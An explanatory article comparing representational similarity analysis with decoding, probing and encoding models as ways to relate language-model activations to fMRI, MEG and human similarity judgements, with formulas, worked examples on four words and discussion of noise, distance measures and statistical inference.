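# Representational similarity analysis, decoding and probing as ways to compare language models with human brains and judgements

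## What is compared, and the methods for comparing it

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from large amounts of text. For each word or sentence, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, one per unit, which researchers treat as the model's representation of that word or sentence. The human data usually come either from scans of people's brain activity while they read the same sentence or from their ratings of how alike two words are. Neuroscientists, psychologists and computer scientists compare the model's representations with these data to learn whether a model organises language in anything like the way people do, and which models come closest.

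Most comparisons use one of two families of methods. The first, representational similarity analysis (RSA), compares how each system arranges the same items by similarity. The second is learned mappings, which are functions that researchers fit from a representation to something else, such as a property of the stimulus or another system's responses. These include decoders, probes and encoding models.

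Both families of methods exist because the systems being compared have no matching parts. A layer of a language model may have thousands of units. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity, divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and no voxel corresponds to a particular model unit. A rating study has no such parts, only one number for each pair of words. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) set out RSA in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, starting from this problem of matching model units to measured channels. They noted that it also arises between different kinds of brain recording.

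### The items-by-channels matrix

Models and brain recordings both yield a matrix with a row for each item (a word, a sentence, a picture) and a column for each channel. A channel is one measured dimension, and van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025), in *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, give voxels, sensors, neurons and model features as examples. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, call each row, which holds the system's response to one item across all channels, an activity pattern. They call each column, which holds one channel's response across all items, an activity profile.

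Suppose a model and a person are both given the same 200 sentences, and the responses of each are recorded in a matrix with one row per sentence, in the same order. One matrix may have 4,096 columns and the other 10,000, with no given correspondence between the two sets of columns. A learned mapping fits weights that connect them. RSA discards the columns and keeps only the relations among the rows.

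"Representation" in this setting means little more than a row of the matrix. Many neuroscientists define the word more narrowly. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, for instance, reserve it for activity that other neurons use in a way that contributes to behaviour. The comparison itself doesn't require assuming that the activity is used this way, as van den Bosch and colleagues point out, though interpreting a score may.

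| Method | Input | Output | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Brain activity patterns | A stimulus, a property of it, or its model vector | Does the brain activity carry this information? |
| Probing | Model activations | A chosen property of the item | Do the activations carry this property? |
| Encoding model | Features of the stimulus, such as model activations | Predicted response of each brain channel | How much of the brain response do these features account for? |
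| RSA | Two tables of dissimilarities over the same items | A score for their agreement | Do the two systems arrange the items alike? |

### Decoding, probing and encoding models

Decoding predicts the stimulus from brain activity. *Canonical template tracking* (Palenciano, Senoussi and colleagues, 2023) describes the common version, in which a researcher trains a classifier to find a boundary between the activity patterns for two conditions, such as animate and inanimate things, then tests it on new patterns without their labels and counts the correct predictions. With two equally common categories, random guessing is right 50% of the time, so accuracy reliably above 50% is evidence that the activity carries information about the category. The target can also be a vector. In language studies, researchers often fit a regression from voxels to the vector that a language model produces for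 each sentence, then check whether the predicted vector is closer to the correct sentence's vector than to the others.

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, give an exact account of what a decoder estimates. Let s be the property and r the neural response. The entropy H(s) is the uncertainty about s before anyone looks at the brain, and the mutual information I(s; r) is the part of that uncertainty that r removes. They then define

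sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s),

which runs from 0 to 1. If half the words in a study name animals, H(s) is 1 bit. A decoder that outputs probabilities, and whose average logarithmic loss on new words is 0.25 bits, has removed 0.75 bits, so the estimate of sensitivity is 0.75. In principle that is a lower bound. The decoder may be too simple to pick up everything in r (a linear one misses curved relations), or the data may be too few to fit it well.

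Probing applies the same method to the language model. The researcher leaves the model unchanged, collects its activations for many words, and trains a small predictor to recover a chosen property from them, such as part of speech or whether the word names an animal. A good score could reflect what the probe itself has learned, so some studies add control tasks with arbitrary labels.

Encoding models run in the opposite direction, from a description of the stimulus to the brain response. When a language model supplies the description, the researcher predicts each voxel as a weighted sum of the model's units, with a separate set of weights for every voxel. The usual scores are the correlation between predicted and measured responses, or the proportion of variance explained,

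1 − var(r − m(s)) / var(r),

where m(s) is the model's prediction. Pohl and colleagues connect encoding scores to a quantity they name specificity, I(s; r) / H(r). It has the same numerator as sensitivity and a different denominator, and the two can come apart. A brain region might distinguish animals from vehicles perfectly well while most of its activity varies for other reasons, such as noise or arousal. A decoder for that distinction would then do well, and an encoding model with that distinction as its only feature would do badly.

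The number of weights is a practical difficulty. With 1,000 model units and 300 sentences, the researcher has to find 1,000 weights per voxel from 300 responses, and endlessly many sets of weights will fit those responses exactly. Ridge regression, the standard remedy, minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large weights:

Σ(measured − predicted)² + λ Σ(weight)².

A larger λ pulls the weights towards zero. Van den Bosch and colleagues warn that seemingly minor choices, such as the value of λ, can change the results substantially.

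A fitted function scores better on the data used to fit it than on new data, so every learned mapping needs cross-validation. In five-fold cross-validation, for example, a researcher divides 300 sentences into five groups of 60, fits the mapping on 240 sentences, tests it on the remaining 60, and repeats this until each group has been the test set once. The average of the five scores estimates how well the mapping would do on new sentences. Holding out sentences tests whether the mapping generalises to new sentences in the same people, while holding out people tests whether it generalises to new people with the same sentences. A study can also hold out both, which is a harder test.

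### Representational similarity analysis

The idea behind RSA is older than brain scanning. By the early 1960s psychologists were using multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of similarity judgements into a map with similar items close together. In 1970 Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that researchers should look for a match between the relations among things and the relations among their internal representations, rather than between each thing and its own representation, as they had been doing. They called the first kind of match a second-order isomorphism and the other a first-order one. For example, the internal representation of a square should be closer to that of a rectangle than to that of a green flash, but there is no reason to expect it to be square.

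In 1998, Edelman and colleagues applied multidimensional scaling to patterns of voxel activity in human visual cortex. The resulting map of object categories closely resembled one made from people's similarity judgements, according to the review *Examining Similarity Structure*. Ten years later, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini generalised the approach to connect brain measurements, behaviour and computational models. Another study from that period, described in *Representational maps in the brain*, compared fMRI in people with recordings from single neurons in monkeys while both looked at pictures of animate and inanimate objects. Whereas Shepard and Chipman had related things in the world to representations of them, RSA lets researchers relate any two systems that have responded to the same items, without needing a physical description of the items.

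Van den Bosch and colleagues divide representational similarity analysis into four steps: estimate the activity patterns, compute the dissimilarities, compare the resulting tables, and do the statistics.

For a language model, researchers read the patterns directly from the activations of a layer. Brain patterns take more work to estimate. In fMRI, researchers usually use a regression to estimate how strongly each voxel responded to each item. Electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG) record electrical and magnetic signals from outside the head many times a second. Researchers average these signals over repeated presentations of an item, and can do so separately for each moment after the item appears.

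Next, the researcher computes a dissimilarity for every pair of items and collects the values in a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). One common measure is 1 minus the correlation between the two activity patterns, though the choice of measure matters. The matrix is symmetric, so N items give N(N − 1)/2 distinct values, which is 6 for four words and 4,950 for a hundred. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the RDM as capturing which distinctions a representation emphasises and which it plays down.

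Judgements can produce an RDM without any channels, for example from ratings of how different two words are. In an odd-one-out task, the researcher can measure the dissimilarity of two items by counting how often people separate them. Asking about every pair becomes impractical as the number of items grows, so larger studies have people arrange many items at once by similarity, or fit a model that places the items in a space and estimates the missing distances.

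Noise makes the distances from brain data too large on average. Suppose a voxel responds identically to two words, so the true difference is zero, but noise makes the measured difference 0.5 in one run and −0.3 in another. Squaring gives 0.25 and 0.09, so the average is above zero. A cross-validated distance instead multiplies the differences from separate runs, here 0.5 × −0.3 = −0.15. Over many pairs of runs, the positive and negative products cancel, and the average is the true value. This use of cross-validation differs from testing a fitted function, and it requires repeated measurements of each item. The resulting distances can occasionally be negative, and van den Bosch and colleagues advise keeping the negative values because replacing them with zero would bring the bias back.

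To compare two RDMs, the researcher lists the values in each, one per pair of items, and correlates the lists. Spearman's correlation uses only the ranks, so it suits cases where nobody expects a model's distances to be proportional to people's ratings. Van den Bosch and colleagues prefer a variant, ρa, when a model predicts many tied distances, because the ordinary version favours such models. This step needs cross-validation if the researcher reweights the model's features to improve the match, but not if the model's RDM is fixed, because nothing is then fitted.

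In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, Hebart and colleagues (2023) correlated a table of people's similarity judgements about objects with tables from fMRI and from MEG. They did not need to match voxels to MEG sensors to do this. The fMRI match was strongest in ventral temporal and lateral occipital areas, which lie towards the underside and the back of the brain. The MEG match appeared 80 to 100 milliseconds after the picture did.

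The last step is to test whether the agreement would hold up in another sample. The values in an RDM aren't independent. With 100 words, each word appears in 99 pairs, so one badly measured word affects all 99 values. Treating all 4,950 values as separate observations would therefore exaggerate the evidence. The most common tests use variation between participants, which supports a conclusion about new people and the same items. To generalise to new items as well, researchers use the bootstrap, repeatedly drawing items and people at random with replacement and recomputing the score to see how much it varies. Simply resampling both at once counts measurement noise roughly three times, so the estimate needs a correction.

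Even a perfect model wouldn't score 1. People differ and every measurement is noisy, so no single RDM can match everyone's. The noise ceiling estimates the score the true model would reach. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, give it an upper and a lower bound. For the upper bound, they find the single RDM that best fits all the participants, which no model can beat on those data. For the lower bound, they leave a participant out, find the best RDM for everyone else, and score it on the person left out.

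*Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, a study of models of hearing, uses a typical lower bound on the noise ceiling. The researchers correlated each participant's RDM with the average RDM of the other participants, using 82 test sounds from a set of 165. They repeated this over 10 splits of the sounds, took the median for each participant, and then averaged over participants. A model that correlates at 0.30 with brain data looks poor compared with a perfect 1 but fairly good compared with a ceiling of 0.35. If a model reaches the ceiling, the data at hand can't reject it, but more data might. Encoding studies also use ceilings, estimated for example from how consistent a person's responses are when a stimulus is repeated.

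### Four words worked through

This example uses the words dog, cat, car and truck. The model's dissimilarities come from its activations. The human dissimilarities are average ratings, invented for this example, with higher numbers for less similar pairs.

| Pair | Model | People | Model rank | People's rank | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 0.20 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
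| dog–car | 0.80 | 6.0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| dog–truck | 0.90 | 6.5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| cat–car | 0.70 | 6.2 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| cat–truck | 0.85 | 6.8 | 5 | 6 | −1 | 1 |
| car–truck | 0.30 | 1.2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With no ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference in rank and n is the number of pairs. Here the squared differences add up to 6 and n is 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/210, or 0.83. The Pearson correlation of the raw values is higher, at 0.97, because it gives most weight to the large gap between the two same-category pairs and the other four, which appears in both the model's and people's values, and little weight to the small reversals within each group.

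That gap accounts for much of the 0.83 as well. If the order within each group of pairs were random, the gap alone would still produce a Spearman correlation of 0.69 on average. A simple significance test recomputes the correlation for all 24 ways of assigning the four labels in one table. Three of them, including the true one, reach 0.83 or more, which gives a p-value of 0.125. Swapping "dog" and "cat" in the human table even raises the correlation to 0.94. Four words can show little more than that both systems separate animals from vehicles.

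A probe for whether a word names an animal would start from the model's activations for four words, with dog and cat labelled "yes" and car and truck labelled "no". Training and testing it on the same words would be uninformative, because with three or more channels a linear boundary can almost always split four points in any way. The test should therefore hold out one word at a time. A very simple probe gives the held-out word the label of its nearest neighbour among the other three, which can be found from the distances in the table. Dog and cat are nearest to each other, at 0.20, and so are car and truck, at 0.30, so the probe labels all four words correctly, for an accuracy of 100%.

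The probe's score depends only on the model, not on the human ratings. It also misses much of the arrangement. Swapping the model's values for dog–truck and cat–car leaves the probe's score at 100% but lowers Spearman's correlation with people from 0.83 to 0.66. Palenciano and colleagues point out more generally that quite different arrangements can give a classifier similar accuracy. The correlation, however, doesn't identify the property behind the agreement, which here could be whether something is alive, has wheels or is made of metal.

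Researchers disagree about how these methods relate. Some favour RSA for comparing unlike systems because it doesn't require their channels to correspond and can use judgements as easily as brain recordings. Others favour learned mappings because a fitted function makes explicit predictions about new items and lets researchers test for a specific property. Others reconcile the two, arguing that both kinds of method measure related aspects of one representational geometry, the arrangement of items defined by all their pairwise distances. Sceptics argue that a high score from either kind of method doesn't show that a model and a brain carry out the same computation.

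## The case for comparing patterns of similarity

Proponents of RSA first point out that it doesn't require matching channels between the systems being compared. The review *Representational geometry* notes that working out which channels correspond can be hard and generally takes a separate experimental data set. RSA compares tables of distances instead, which the review calls the "representational dissimilarity trick".

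Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox meets blackbox*, applied this method to language by comparing several language models with fMRI scans of eight people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter novel. The models' vectors had between 300 and 1,024 dimensions, and each scan covered about 40,000 voxels, so a linear mapping from the largest model layer to every voxel would have had about 41 million weights. The researchers avoided fitting any such weights by computing cosine similarities among a model's vectors and among the scans, then correlating the two tables. They also used this procedure to compare the models with one another, and to compare one model with itself when it received more or less of the preceding story.

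RSA is also symmetric, because correlating two RDMs gives the same result in either direction. Van den Bosch and colleagues point out that an encoding model may predict system B well from system A while the reverse prediction barely beats chance. That asymmetry is acceptable when the aim is to predict a brain from a model, but awkward when the aim is to measure how alike two models are.

RSA therefore needs no correspondence between channels, but it does need one between items, since row 12 must stand for the same sentence in both tables. (Unsupervised alignment, discussed later with the judgement studies, tries to remove even this requirement.) The researcher also chooses which channels to include. Abnar and colleagues kept the 16 brain regions whose responses were most alike across participants. They also had to match words to scans, because blood oxygen peaks four to six seconds after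 neurons fire.

### Further arguments, and how far they go

RSA with a fixed model has no weights to fit, so it cannot overfit, and every item can serve as test data. This helps when there are few items.

The argument fails once the researcher chooses among models on the same data. Many studies compute a score for every layer and report the best, which amounts to fitting one parameter, the layer number. Van den Bosch and colleagues treat this in their toolbox as a "selection model" that needs held-out data like any other fitted model. The best layer can score much higher than the average layer. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared vectors for colour words with a map of perceived colour. When they gave BERT each word on its own, its best layer reached a correlation of 0.16, against an average of 0.01 across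 layers.

Proponents also argue that RSA describes the whole geometry, while a decoder or probe tests for one property chosen beforehand. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that a linear decoder uses a single projection of the activity patterns, meaning their positions along one line through the space. The full set of distances captures what any linear decoder could extract, provided the researcher measures them in a space where the noise is equally large in every direction.

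This is a good argument for the RDM and a weaker one for the RSA score. The usual analysis reduces the whole table to one correlation, and two models could get the same correlation by matching different parts of the table. Researchers can recover some of the detail by correlating the tables row by row, as Abdou and colleagues also did to get a separate score for each colour. Or they can build a table for each property of interest. *Mapping the dynamics of visual feature coding* showed people 256 images that varied in contrast, colour, orientation and spatial frequency (the fineness of the pattern). The researchers built one table per feature and designed the images so that the tables were almost uncorrelated, which let them relate brain activity to each feature separately. But this meant choosing the properties in advance, as in a decoding study.

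The same study shows how RSA can use data that exist only as similarities. The behavioural table came from an odd-one-out task, and the neural table came from decoding, where the distance between two images was how well a classifier could tell them apart. Both tables contain a number for each pair of images, so RSA can compare them directly.

A learned mapping would need coordinates for each image, which a researcher could get by fitting a model that places the images in a space. RSA can skip this model, which is an advantage because the model might be wrong. The advantage shrinks as the number of images grows, because 256 images make 32,640 pairs and large RSA studies often need the same kind of model to estimate distances that weren't measured.

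Finally, RSA can test hypotheses that aren't expressed as vectors, because a model only has to supply an RDM. A hypothesis can be as simple as "words in the same category are more alike than words in different categories". Grammarians' sentence diagrams can also be tested if someone can define how similar two diagrams are, and one of the brain studies discussed later compares sentence graphs in this way. For linguistics this may be the most valuable of the arguments, because rival theories of grammar seldom take the form of lists of numbers. But the score then depends on the similarity measure as well as the theory. A different theory might score higher if similarity were measured by counting the edits needed to turn one diagram into the other instead of the parts they share.

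### Which weaknesses of probing RSA avoids

Abdou and colleagues used both RSA and a learned linear mapping. They justified RSA partly by arguing that, because it has no fitted parameters, it "circumvents many of the various methodological weaknesses associated with the probing paradigm".

RSA avoids the problem of how powerful to make the probe. A flexible probe can memorise its training labels, and a very restricted one can miss information that is there. For their linear mapping, Abdou and colleagues therefore tried a wide range of penalties on the weights and measured how complex each fitted mapping was. They also trained control mappings on randomly reassigned colours and subtracted the control score from the real one. Their RSA needed none of these steps, and they shuffled the colours there only to check that the correlation disappeared.

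Other weaknesses of probing apply equally to RSA. A match between BERT's colour words and perceived colour doesn't show that BERT uses that structure. Either method can pick up a property that is only correlated with the one of interest. Both depend on which items the researcher chooses, and the RSA here used 18 colour words. A probe also learns its weights from data, whereas RSA has no training step to correct a bad choice of distance, method for comparing the tables or statistical test.

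### Measuring the distances

Let x and y be the activity patterns for two items, each a list with one number per channel. The traditional choice is the correlation distance,

d = 1 − r(x, y),

where r is the Pearson correlation across channels. It equals half the squared Euclidean distance after both patterns have had their mean subtracted and been scaled to length one. Van den Bosch and colleagues see good reasons to subtract the mean in fMRI, where each voxel averages over many neurons and so exaggerates the overall level of activity. They are warier of the scaling. Suppose two words barely activate a region, so that both patterns are nearly all noise. Their correlation will be close to 0 and their distance close to 1, which makes them look far apart even though no decoder could distinguish them.

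The Mahalanobis distance measures differences relative to the noise. In its squared form,

d = (x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y),

where Σ is the noise covariance, which records how much each channel varies for reasons unrelated to the item and how far the channels vary together. Take two channels with independent noise, with a variance of 1 in one and 4 in the other, and two words that differ by 2 on both. The squared Euclidean distance is 4 + 4 = 8. The Mahalanobis version is 4/1 + 4/4 = 5, because a difference of 2 means less in the noisier channel. Larger values now correspond to pairs that are easier to tell apart.

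Noise inflates both distances, as in the earlier example with two runs, and a little algebra shows by how much. For a single channel, write the measured difference as δ + ε, where δ is the true difference and ε the error. Its square is

δ² + 2δε + ε².

The middle term averages out to zero, and the last term averages out to the variance of the noise. Averaging M runs of the experiment before squaring reduces this excess to the variance divided by M, but doesn't remove it. With many channels, almost all the noise is perpendicular to the line joining the two patterns, so it tends to push them apart.

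The cross-validated form of the Mahalanobis distance is known as crossnobis:

d = 1/(M(M − 1)) · Σ over i ≠ j of (xᵢ − yᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (xⱼ − yⱼ),

where xᵢ is the pattern measured for the first item in run i. It has no ε² term, because it never multiplies a run's error by itself.

The correction makes the estimates more variable. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020) derived the size of this increase in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*. With M runs, the part of the variance that comes from multiplying noise by noise grows by a factor of M/(M − 1), so it doubles with two runs and rises by 14% with eight.

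Whether that is worth doing depends on whether the noise affects all pairs equally. If it does, it adds the same constant to every squared distance, which doesn't change any correlation between tables. But if one item has fewer usable trials than the rest, all its distances are inflated, and if two items always appear close together in time, their errors are similar and the distance between them is too small.

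Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated the second problem with four items and two models that grouped them differently. The data were pure noise, with a small correlation of 0.15 between the errors of neighbouring items. Ordinary distances and a Pearson correlation favoured one model about 77% of the time, even though neither was correct. Cross-validated distances and a cosine picked each model equally often. When the simulated data did contain a signal, the ordinary method chose correctly about 65% of the time, regardless of how many runs the data were divided into. The cross-validated method did worse than this with two runs and better with more. In a further simulation with independent noise, the ordinary method always did better.

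### Comparing the tables

Once there are two tables, the researcher has to decide how much of the numbers to take seriously. A rank correlation uses only their order. A Pearson correlation also uses the relative sizes of the gaps, but ignores any constant added to all the distances. The cosine treats zero as meaningful too, so a predicted distance twice as large should be twice as large in the data. If d and m are the lists of measured and predicted distances,

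cosine = dᵀm / √(dᵀd · mᵀm).

All of these treat the entries as separate pieces of evidence, although distances that share an item also share its measurement error. In the simplest case, with independent noise and no true differences, Diedrichsen and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.25 between two such estimates. The whitened cosine takes this into account:

whitened cosine = dᵀV⁻¹m / √(dᵀV⁻¹d · mᵀV⁻¹m),

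where V describes how the errors in the distances vary together. The main effect is to give less weight to the average of all the distances, which is the least reliable thing in the table. With 40 items it is 40 times as variable as most other aspects of the pattern.

Suppose the squared distances in the brain data for the four words in the earlier example are 1 within a category (dog–cat, car–truck) and 4 between categories. The "strong" model predicts these same values, the "weak" model predicts 1 within categories and 2 between them, and the "flat" model predicts that all pairs are equally far apart.

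| Comparator | Flat model | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman or Pearson | undefined | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cosine | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.73 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Unlike the correlations, both cosines can separate the weak model from the strong one, and whitening widens the gap. But the flat model contains no information about animals or vehicles and still scores 0.90 or 0.73, so a cosine of 0.9 isn't impressive in itself. Diedrichsen and colleagues recommend reporting a flat model as a baseline.

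They also tested the comparators on data simulated from the designs of three fMRI experiments, two on finger movements and one on 92 pictures of objects. Whitening made the choice of model substantially more accurate, often close to the best that any method could achieve on such data. Linear centred kernel alignment (linear CKA), a score that machine-learning researchers use to compare neural networks, is in one sense a form of RSA, because it is identical to the whitened cosine when the researcher uses ordinary distances and the noise is independent.

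Van den Bosch and colleagues base the choice on whether the models predict ratios of distances or only their order, whether the errors for different items are independent and equally large, and whether the experiment measured each item repeatedly, so that cross-validation is possible.

| Predictions | Independent, equal errors? | Repeated measurements? | Recommended distance and comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
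| Ratios | Yes | Yes | Crossnobis with whitened cosine, or Mahalanobis with whitened Pearson |
| Ratios | Yes | No | Mahalanobis with linear CKA |
| Ratios | No | Yes | Crossnobis with whitened cosine |
| Order only | Yes | Either | Mahalanobis with the rank correlation ρa |
| Order only | No | Yes | Crossnobis with ρa |
| Either | No | No | Change the experiment |

The last row is a problem for research on language, because people in a story-reading study usually read each passage once, and scans taken seconds apart have correlated errors. The Harry Potter data that Abnar and colleagues used seem to have both features. In such data, even the order of the distances may be wrong, and neighbouring passages may look more alike than they are.

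A language model normally gives the same activations every time it processes the same text, so its distances contain no measurement noise and need no cross-validation. Only the human data need repeated measurements.

### New people and new items

The most common test of whether one model beats another uses only the variation between participants, so it can't support a conclusion about new items. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* demonstrates the problem by simulating experiments with two models that were equally good over a pool of 1,000 items. Each experiment used a smaller set drawn from that pool, and on any such set one model will be slightly ahead by luck. Because all the participants respond to the same items, their data tend to favour the same model, and adding participants makes a false positive more likely. With 40 participants, the test found a significant difference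 in up to 60% of experiments, when it should have done so in 5%.

Bootstrapping the items as well as the people solves this. If a sample includes an item twice, the distance between the two copies is a meaningless zero, so that entry has to be removed.

A small example shows how the correction for measurement noise works. Suppose differences between people contribute a variance of 2, differences between items 3, and noise 1, for a true total of 6. Resampling people alone gives 2 + 1 = 3, because the noise comes along with them. Resampling items alone gives 3 + 1 = 4. Resampling both gives 2 + 3 + 3 = 8, with the noise counted three times. The corrected estimate is

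2 × (people alone + items alone) − both,

or 2 × (3 + 4) − 8 = 6. (The formula is approximate, and the exact version includes small adjustments for sample size.)

The researchers tested the method by simulating fMRI data from one layer of an image-recognition network and trying to identify the layer. The corrected estimate was accurate with at least 20 participants and 40 items, and a wrong layer scored significantly higher than the true one in only 0.3% of simulations. The items caused more of the variation than the participants did, so adding items helped more than adding participants. By that standard, Abnar and colleagues' study with eight readers and Abdou and colleagues' study with 18 colour words were both small.

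### Assumptions that remain when nothing is fitted

Critics object that leaving out the weights doesn't make an analysis neutral. A squared Euclidean distance with weights would be

d = Σₖ wₖ² (xₖ − yₖ)²,

where k runs over the channels. Standard RSA sets every w to 1. In practice this leaves the weighting to the scale of the model's activations. If one unit varies ten times as much as the others, it contributes a hundred times as much to the distance, whether or not it has anything to do with meaning. The correlation distance doesn't fix this, since it rescales whole patterns and not individual units.

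Weighting the features equally therefore assumes that the brain contains the model's features in the same proportions as the model does. This is a strong assumption, and few people who train language models intend to make it. A low RSA score could mean that the model lacks the relevant features or has them in the wrong proportions. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, a paper by advocates of RSA, deep networks usually need weighted features to match brain responses well.

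The measurement can also distort the proportions. Researchers usually don't know how widely each voxel averages over the surrounding neurons, and van den Bosch and colleagues warn that a model with a fixed guess at this width may do well or badly mainly by luck.

Their toolbox lets researchers fit the weights, which is called reweighted RSA. This answers the objection, but researchers can then no longer claim that nothing can be overfitted, and they have much less data for testing. If they split 40 items into five equal groups for cross-validation, they can test only on pairs within the same group, which leaves 140 of the 780 pairs.

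The choice of distance is a hypothesis too. Abdou and colleagues didn't use distances in colour space directly. Following earlier work on colour naming, they defined the similarity of two colours as

exp(−0.001 × distance²),

on the theory that beyond a certain point colours simply look different, and moving them further apart changes nothing. On this formula colours 60 units apart have a similarity of 0.03 and colours 80 units apart 0.002, which is practically the same. However, they then compared the tables with a rank correlation, and the formula leaves the order of the pairs unchanged. Their theory about distant colours therefore had no effect on the scores, though with a Pearson correlation it would have.

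Lin (2023), in *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond*, proposed a transformation that changes the ranks of the distances between patterns. It sets distances below a lower threshold to 0 and those above an upper threshold to 1, and keeps gradation only in between. Lin reasons that a brain can't tell very close patterns apart and can tell all distant ones apart almost perfectly, so variation at either end may mean little.

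One of Lin's examples is a set of patterns arranged in a figure of eight. In one version the two strands cross in the middle, and in another they pass each other with a small gap. The ordinary RDMs are nearly identical, because only a few short distances differ. The transformed tables show the crossing if the thresholds are low enough. In fMRI data from 24 people, the transformed tables identified brain regions about as accurately as ordinary RDMs did, so the choice between them depends on whether the researcher cares about the overall shape or about which items are neighbours.

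## The case for decoding, probing and encoding models

RSA compares whole activity patterns, while researchers can use a learned mapping to test for one property at a time. For example, a researcher can train a probe for grammatical number on each layer of a language model to find out which layers carry that property and how well the probe recovers it for words outside the training set. Encoding models also predict each voxel's response to a new sentence, so new data can contradict them directly.

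*Does the brain represent words?* (Gauthier and Ivanova, 2018) describes two early fMRI studies that show the appeal of these methods. In 2008 Mitchell and colleagues described nouns by how often they occur with each of 25 verbs of sensing and movement. A mapping from these frequencies predicted brain responses to new nouns better than chance. In 2014 Wehbe and colleagues labelled every word of a Harry Potter story with visual, syntactic, semantic and discourse features (Abnar and colleagues later reused the brain recordings). By fitting one set at a time, they could work out which brain regions responded to which kind of information.

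Learned mappings can also find information that hardly affects an RDM. Suppose a layer has 768 units. One unit has the value 0.5 for plural words and −0.5 for singular ones. The other 767 are independent of grammatical number and of each other, and each is normally distributed with variance 1. Those 767 units contribute 1,534 on average to the squared distance between two words, with a standard deviation of about 78 across pairs. A difference in number adds 1. A table recording only whether two words differ in number would therefore correlate with the full RDM at about 0.006. A linear probe trained on enough words could put nearly all its weight on the one informative unit and classify almost every new word correctly.

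In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a real network, wav2vec2, which processes recorded speech. After they tuned it to identify speakers, a decoder could still recover speech sounds from the top layers, although speech-sound features explained almost none of the variance there. The researchers didn't compute RDMs, but squared distances add up the variance of the units, so a property that explains so little variance should barely affect an RDM. It's also possible that the network doesn't use such weak information.

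### Fitting and scoring a mapping

Let X hold the predictors and Y the targets, with one row per item in each. In an encoding model X contains the language model's activations and Y the voxels, and in a decoder it is the other way round. In this notation, the ridge regression objective given earlier is

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where the double bars stand for the sum of the squares of all the entries. Setting the derivative to zero gives XᵀXW + λW = XᵀY, and so

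W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY,

where I is the identity matrix. When there are more predictors than items, XᵀX has no inverse. Adding a positive λ along its diagonal guarantees one, so the method always gives a single answer.

With only one predictor, the solution is w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ), which is the ordinary regression weight multiplied by Σx² / (Σx² + λ). If λ is 10, a predictor whose squares sum to 100 keeps 91% of its weight, and one whose squares sum to 1 keeps 9%. With many predictors, the same shrinkage applies to each independent direction of variation in X. Ridge regression therefore most strongly shrinks the low-variance information that learned mappings are supposed to be good at finding. Rescaling every unit to the same variance beforehand helps preserve information held by a single low-variance unit, but not a low-variance pattern spread over many units. Recovering such a pattern requires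 a smaller λ and usually more data.

Researchers usually score an encoding model by correlating its predictions with held-out responses in each voxel. In *Mapping Brains with Language Models*, Karamolegkou, Abdou and Søgaard (2023) surveyed more than 30 studies and found that these correlations were low on average, with typically 4% to 40% of voxels reaching significance. Correlation is also unaffected by scale, so predictions that are all twice as large as the measured responses would still score 1.

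Other scores measure how often the researcher can identify an item from its prediction. For pairwise matching accuracy, the researcher holds out two items, predicts a vector for each, and checks whether the correct pairing of predictions with true vectors gives a higher total similarity than the swapped pairing. Guessing is right half the time. For precision at k, the researcher ranks the candidates by their similarity to a prediction and counts how often the right one is in the top k. With n candidates, guessing is right k/n of the time.

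Karamolegkou and colleagues explain why the choice of measure matters. Suppose half the words in a study are short and half are long, and a decoder can recover only this difference from the brain data. It will always match two words of different lengths correctly, and two of the same length half the time, so its pairwise accuracy will be about 0.75. With 60 words, its precision at 1 would be only 1 in 30, because it would be guessing among the 30 words of the right length. Many published pairwise accuracies are between 0.7 and 0.8. In 2019, Minnema and Herbelot used several measures to re-examine one decoding study, and only pairwise accuracy gave a positive result. Karamolegkou and colleagues recommend prioritising stricter measures, and they count precision at k and RSA among these.

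### Choosing the direction and the complexity

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, argue that the research goal should determine both the direction of the mapping (decoder or encoder) and its expressivity, meaning how complicated the function can be.

Shen and colleagues got different results from decoding and encoding. In wav2vec2 before any tuning, a decoder identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. These figures don't show that speaker identity is more prominent, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and number of labels. The researchers therefore also used ridge regression to predict the activations from all the features together, then removed one set of features at a time and measured how much the unexplained variance increased. It increased more when they removed speech sounds than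 when they removed speaker identity.

The reverse mapping also helps separate correlated properties. Many English words nearly always belong to one part of speech, so a probe could predict the part of speech from the word's identity alone. Shen and colleagues tested this in BERT, a language model from 2018, by removing syntactic features from the mapping while keeping vectors for the individual words. The fit got worse, so the activations contained some syntactic information beyond what those word vectors captured. Removing the word vectors made it worse still. The comparison is rough because a larger or richer set of features tends to explain more.

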